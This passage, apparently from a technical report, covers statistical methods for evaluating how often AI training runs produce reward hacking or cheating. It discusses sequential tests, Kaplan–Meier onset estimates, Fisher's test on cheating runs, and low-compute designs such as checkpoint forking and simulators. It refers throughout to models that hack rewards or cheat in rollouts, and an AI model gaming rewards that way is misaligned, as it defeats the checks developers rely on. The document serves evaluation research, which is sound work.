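where *x* is the run's misbehaviour rate and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.11. If the true average is 10% or higher, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can accept the claim as soon as it does. At λ = 1.11, this takes 29 runs without misbehaviour, the same as for a test with a fixed number of runs. But a single run that always misbehaves reduces the product to zero. At λ = 0.5 such a run costs only 45% of the product, but 62 clean runs are needed.

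The guarantee applies to the recipe only if each factor comes from a new run. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe use Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to competition mathematics problems to show the effect of choosing the wrong unit. They tested whether the model's favoured answer had more than half the probability. On average across problems it did not, but a test based on repeated answers to a single problem gave a positive result for 24% of problems. Each positive result was reasonable evidence about that problem but not about the average.

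### Onset times and single long series

When some runs are censored, as in *SimHack*, the standard survival analysis method for onset times is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs in which the behaviour has not yet started. The estimate begins at 100% and, at each onset, is multiplied by the share of runs still under observation in which the behaviour did not start at that time.

For example, suppose five runs are due to last 200 steps. Three start hacking at steps 60, 90 and 140, one crashes at step 100 without having hacked, and one finishes without hacking. After the first two onsets, the estimated share of clean runs is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%. The crash leaves two runs under observation, so the onset at step 140 halves the estimate to 30%. Treating the crashed run as clean would give 40%, and dropping it would give 25%.

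The method assumes that runs which stop early would have behaved like the others. That assumption fails if hacking tends to make runs crash, or if developers stop runs that look suspicious. Marosi and Antal also treat an onset as censored when a run never reaches the required level. They measure onset against the model's prediction error on other text instead of the training step, which separates a real delay from generally slower learning.

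An evaluator with one long run can cut a stable stretch of it into blocks, average each block and treat the averages as independent observations. This works under short memory if the blocks are much longer than the memory. Under long memory, lengthening the blocks doesn't remove the correlation between their averages. In fractional Gaussian noise with *H* = 0.9, neighbouring block averages have a correlation of 0.74 at any block length, the same as between neighbouring points. With ten blocks, the usual standard error is about four times too small.

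Self-normalized methods don't need a block length. They divide *n* times the error of the series' mean by a measure of how far the running total deviates from a straight line. Both quantities grow as *n*^*H* under long memory, so the unknown scale cancels. But the cutoff for a 95% interval still depends on *H*, which is hard to estimate from one run.

### Four cheating runs against none

Suppose a developer trains ten models with a baseline recipe and ten with a treatment meant to prevent cheating. Four baseline models cheat in half of their 1,000 rollouts, and the other 16 models never cheat.

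Pooling the rollouts gives 2,000 cases of cheating in 10,000 for the baseline and none in 10,000 for the treatment. The difference is 47 standard errors, so these two groups of models almost certainly behave differently, but the pooled test can't show that the treatment caused the difference.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would put all four cheating runs in the same group. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four runs out of 20, 210 take all four from the baseline, a probability of 0.043. Counting the equally extreme case in which all four are treated runs doubles this to p = 0.087. A permutation test on the cheating rates gives the same value. The result is suggestive but not significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test would give p = 0.043, but a developer could fairly report that only if they had chosen the test before seeing the results.

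The treated recipe's ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and the exact 95% interval for the baseline's failure rate is 12% to 74%. The treated recipe could therefore fail in a quarter of runs and the baseline in slightly fewer.

Ten runs per recipe were unlikely to settle the question. Even if the treatment always works and the baseline cheats in exactly 40% of runs, Fisher's test reaches significance only 37% of the time. With 16 runs per recipe, that rises to 83%. Showing that the treated recipe fails in at most 5% of runs is a separate task, and it takes 59 runs with no failures. A developer who already accepts that the baseline is unsafe should therefore use any further runs on the treated recipe.

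### When more runs cost too much

Developers may be unable to train a large model ten times, let alone 59. Other designs need less compute, but each relies on an assumption that the developer should state and, where possible, check.

**Smaller models.** Marosi and Antal measured how withholding training data delays a skill in models with 60 million to one billion weights, and used this to predict the delay in models with seven billion. The average error across six skills was 0.058 nats (the unit of prediction error). For comparison, removing 90% of the training signal for replying to check in chess delayed that skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats. They added the predicted delay to the larger model's learning curve, so they still needed at least one large run. The design assumes that the effect of an intervention doesn't change with model size. The shape of the distribution may also change with size.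 Zhao and colleagues saw a low-scoring cluster disappear in a model three times as large.

Copying a checkpoint at 80% of training and finishing each copy with a new seed takes a fifth of a full run's compute per copy. The compute for ten full runs is enough to train one checkpoint and finish 46 copies of it. But those copies share everything that happened before the split, so the method assumes that most of the variation arises afterwards. If training before and after the split each contributes a standard deviation of 5 points, the 46 copies give a standard error of 5.1 points for the recipe's average, against 2.2 for ten full runs. If training before the split contributes only 1 point, 12 copies from each of three independently trained checkpoints give a standard error of 1.0 point, against 1.6 for ten full runs. The developer needs checkpoints from several independent runs to find out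 which case applies.

**Simulators.** The *SimHack* simulator needed only ten runs of a small model. It tracks three outcomes, on the assumption that they cover everything important, so it can't forecast any other kind of misbehaviour. A few real runs left out of the fitting can be used to check its forecasts for recipes similar to those it already covers.

A developer with only one training run can use earlier recipes to estimate the standard deviation between runs. If it was 10 percentage points for those recipes and the new model misbehaves in 30% of rollouts, the new recipe's average across runs is probably between about 10% and 50%. This assumes that the new recipe varies about as much between runs as the old ones did and that its results are roughly normally distributed. Rare bad runs would violate the second assumption.

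With one run and no relevant history, a developer can still estimate how often that model misbehaves on prompts sampled from a described population, with an interval that reflects variation in both prompts and rollouts. This narrower claim may be enough for a release decision, provided the developer releases exactly the weights it tested. A retrained model needs its own evaluation, even if the developer reuses the seed.
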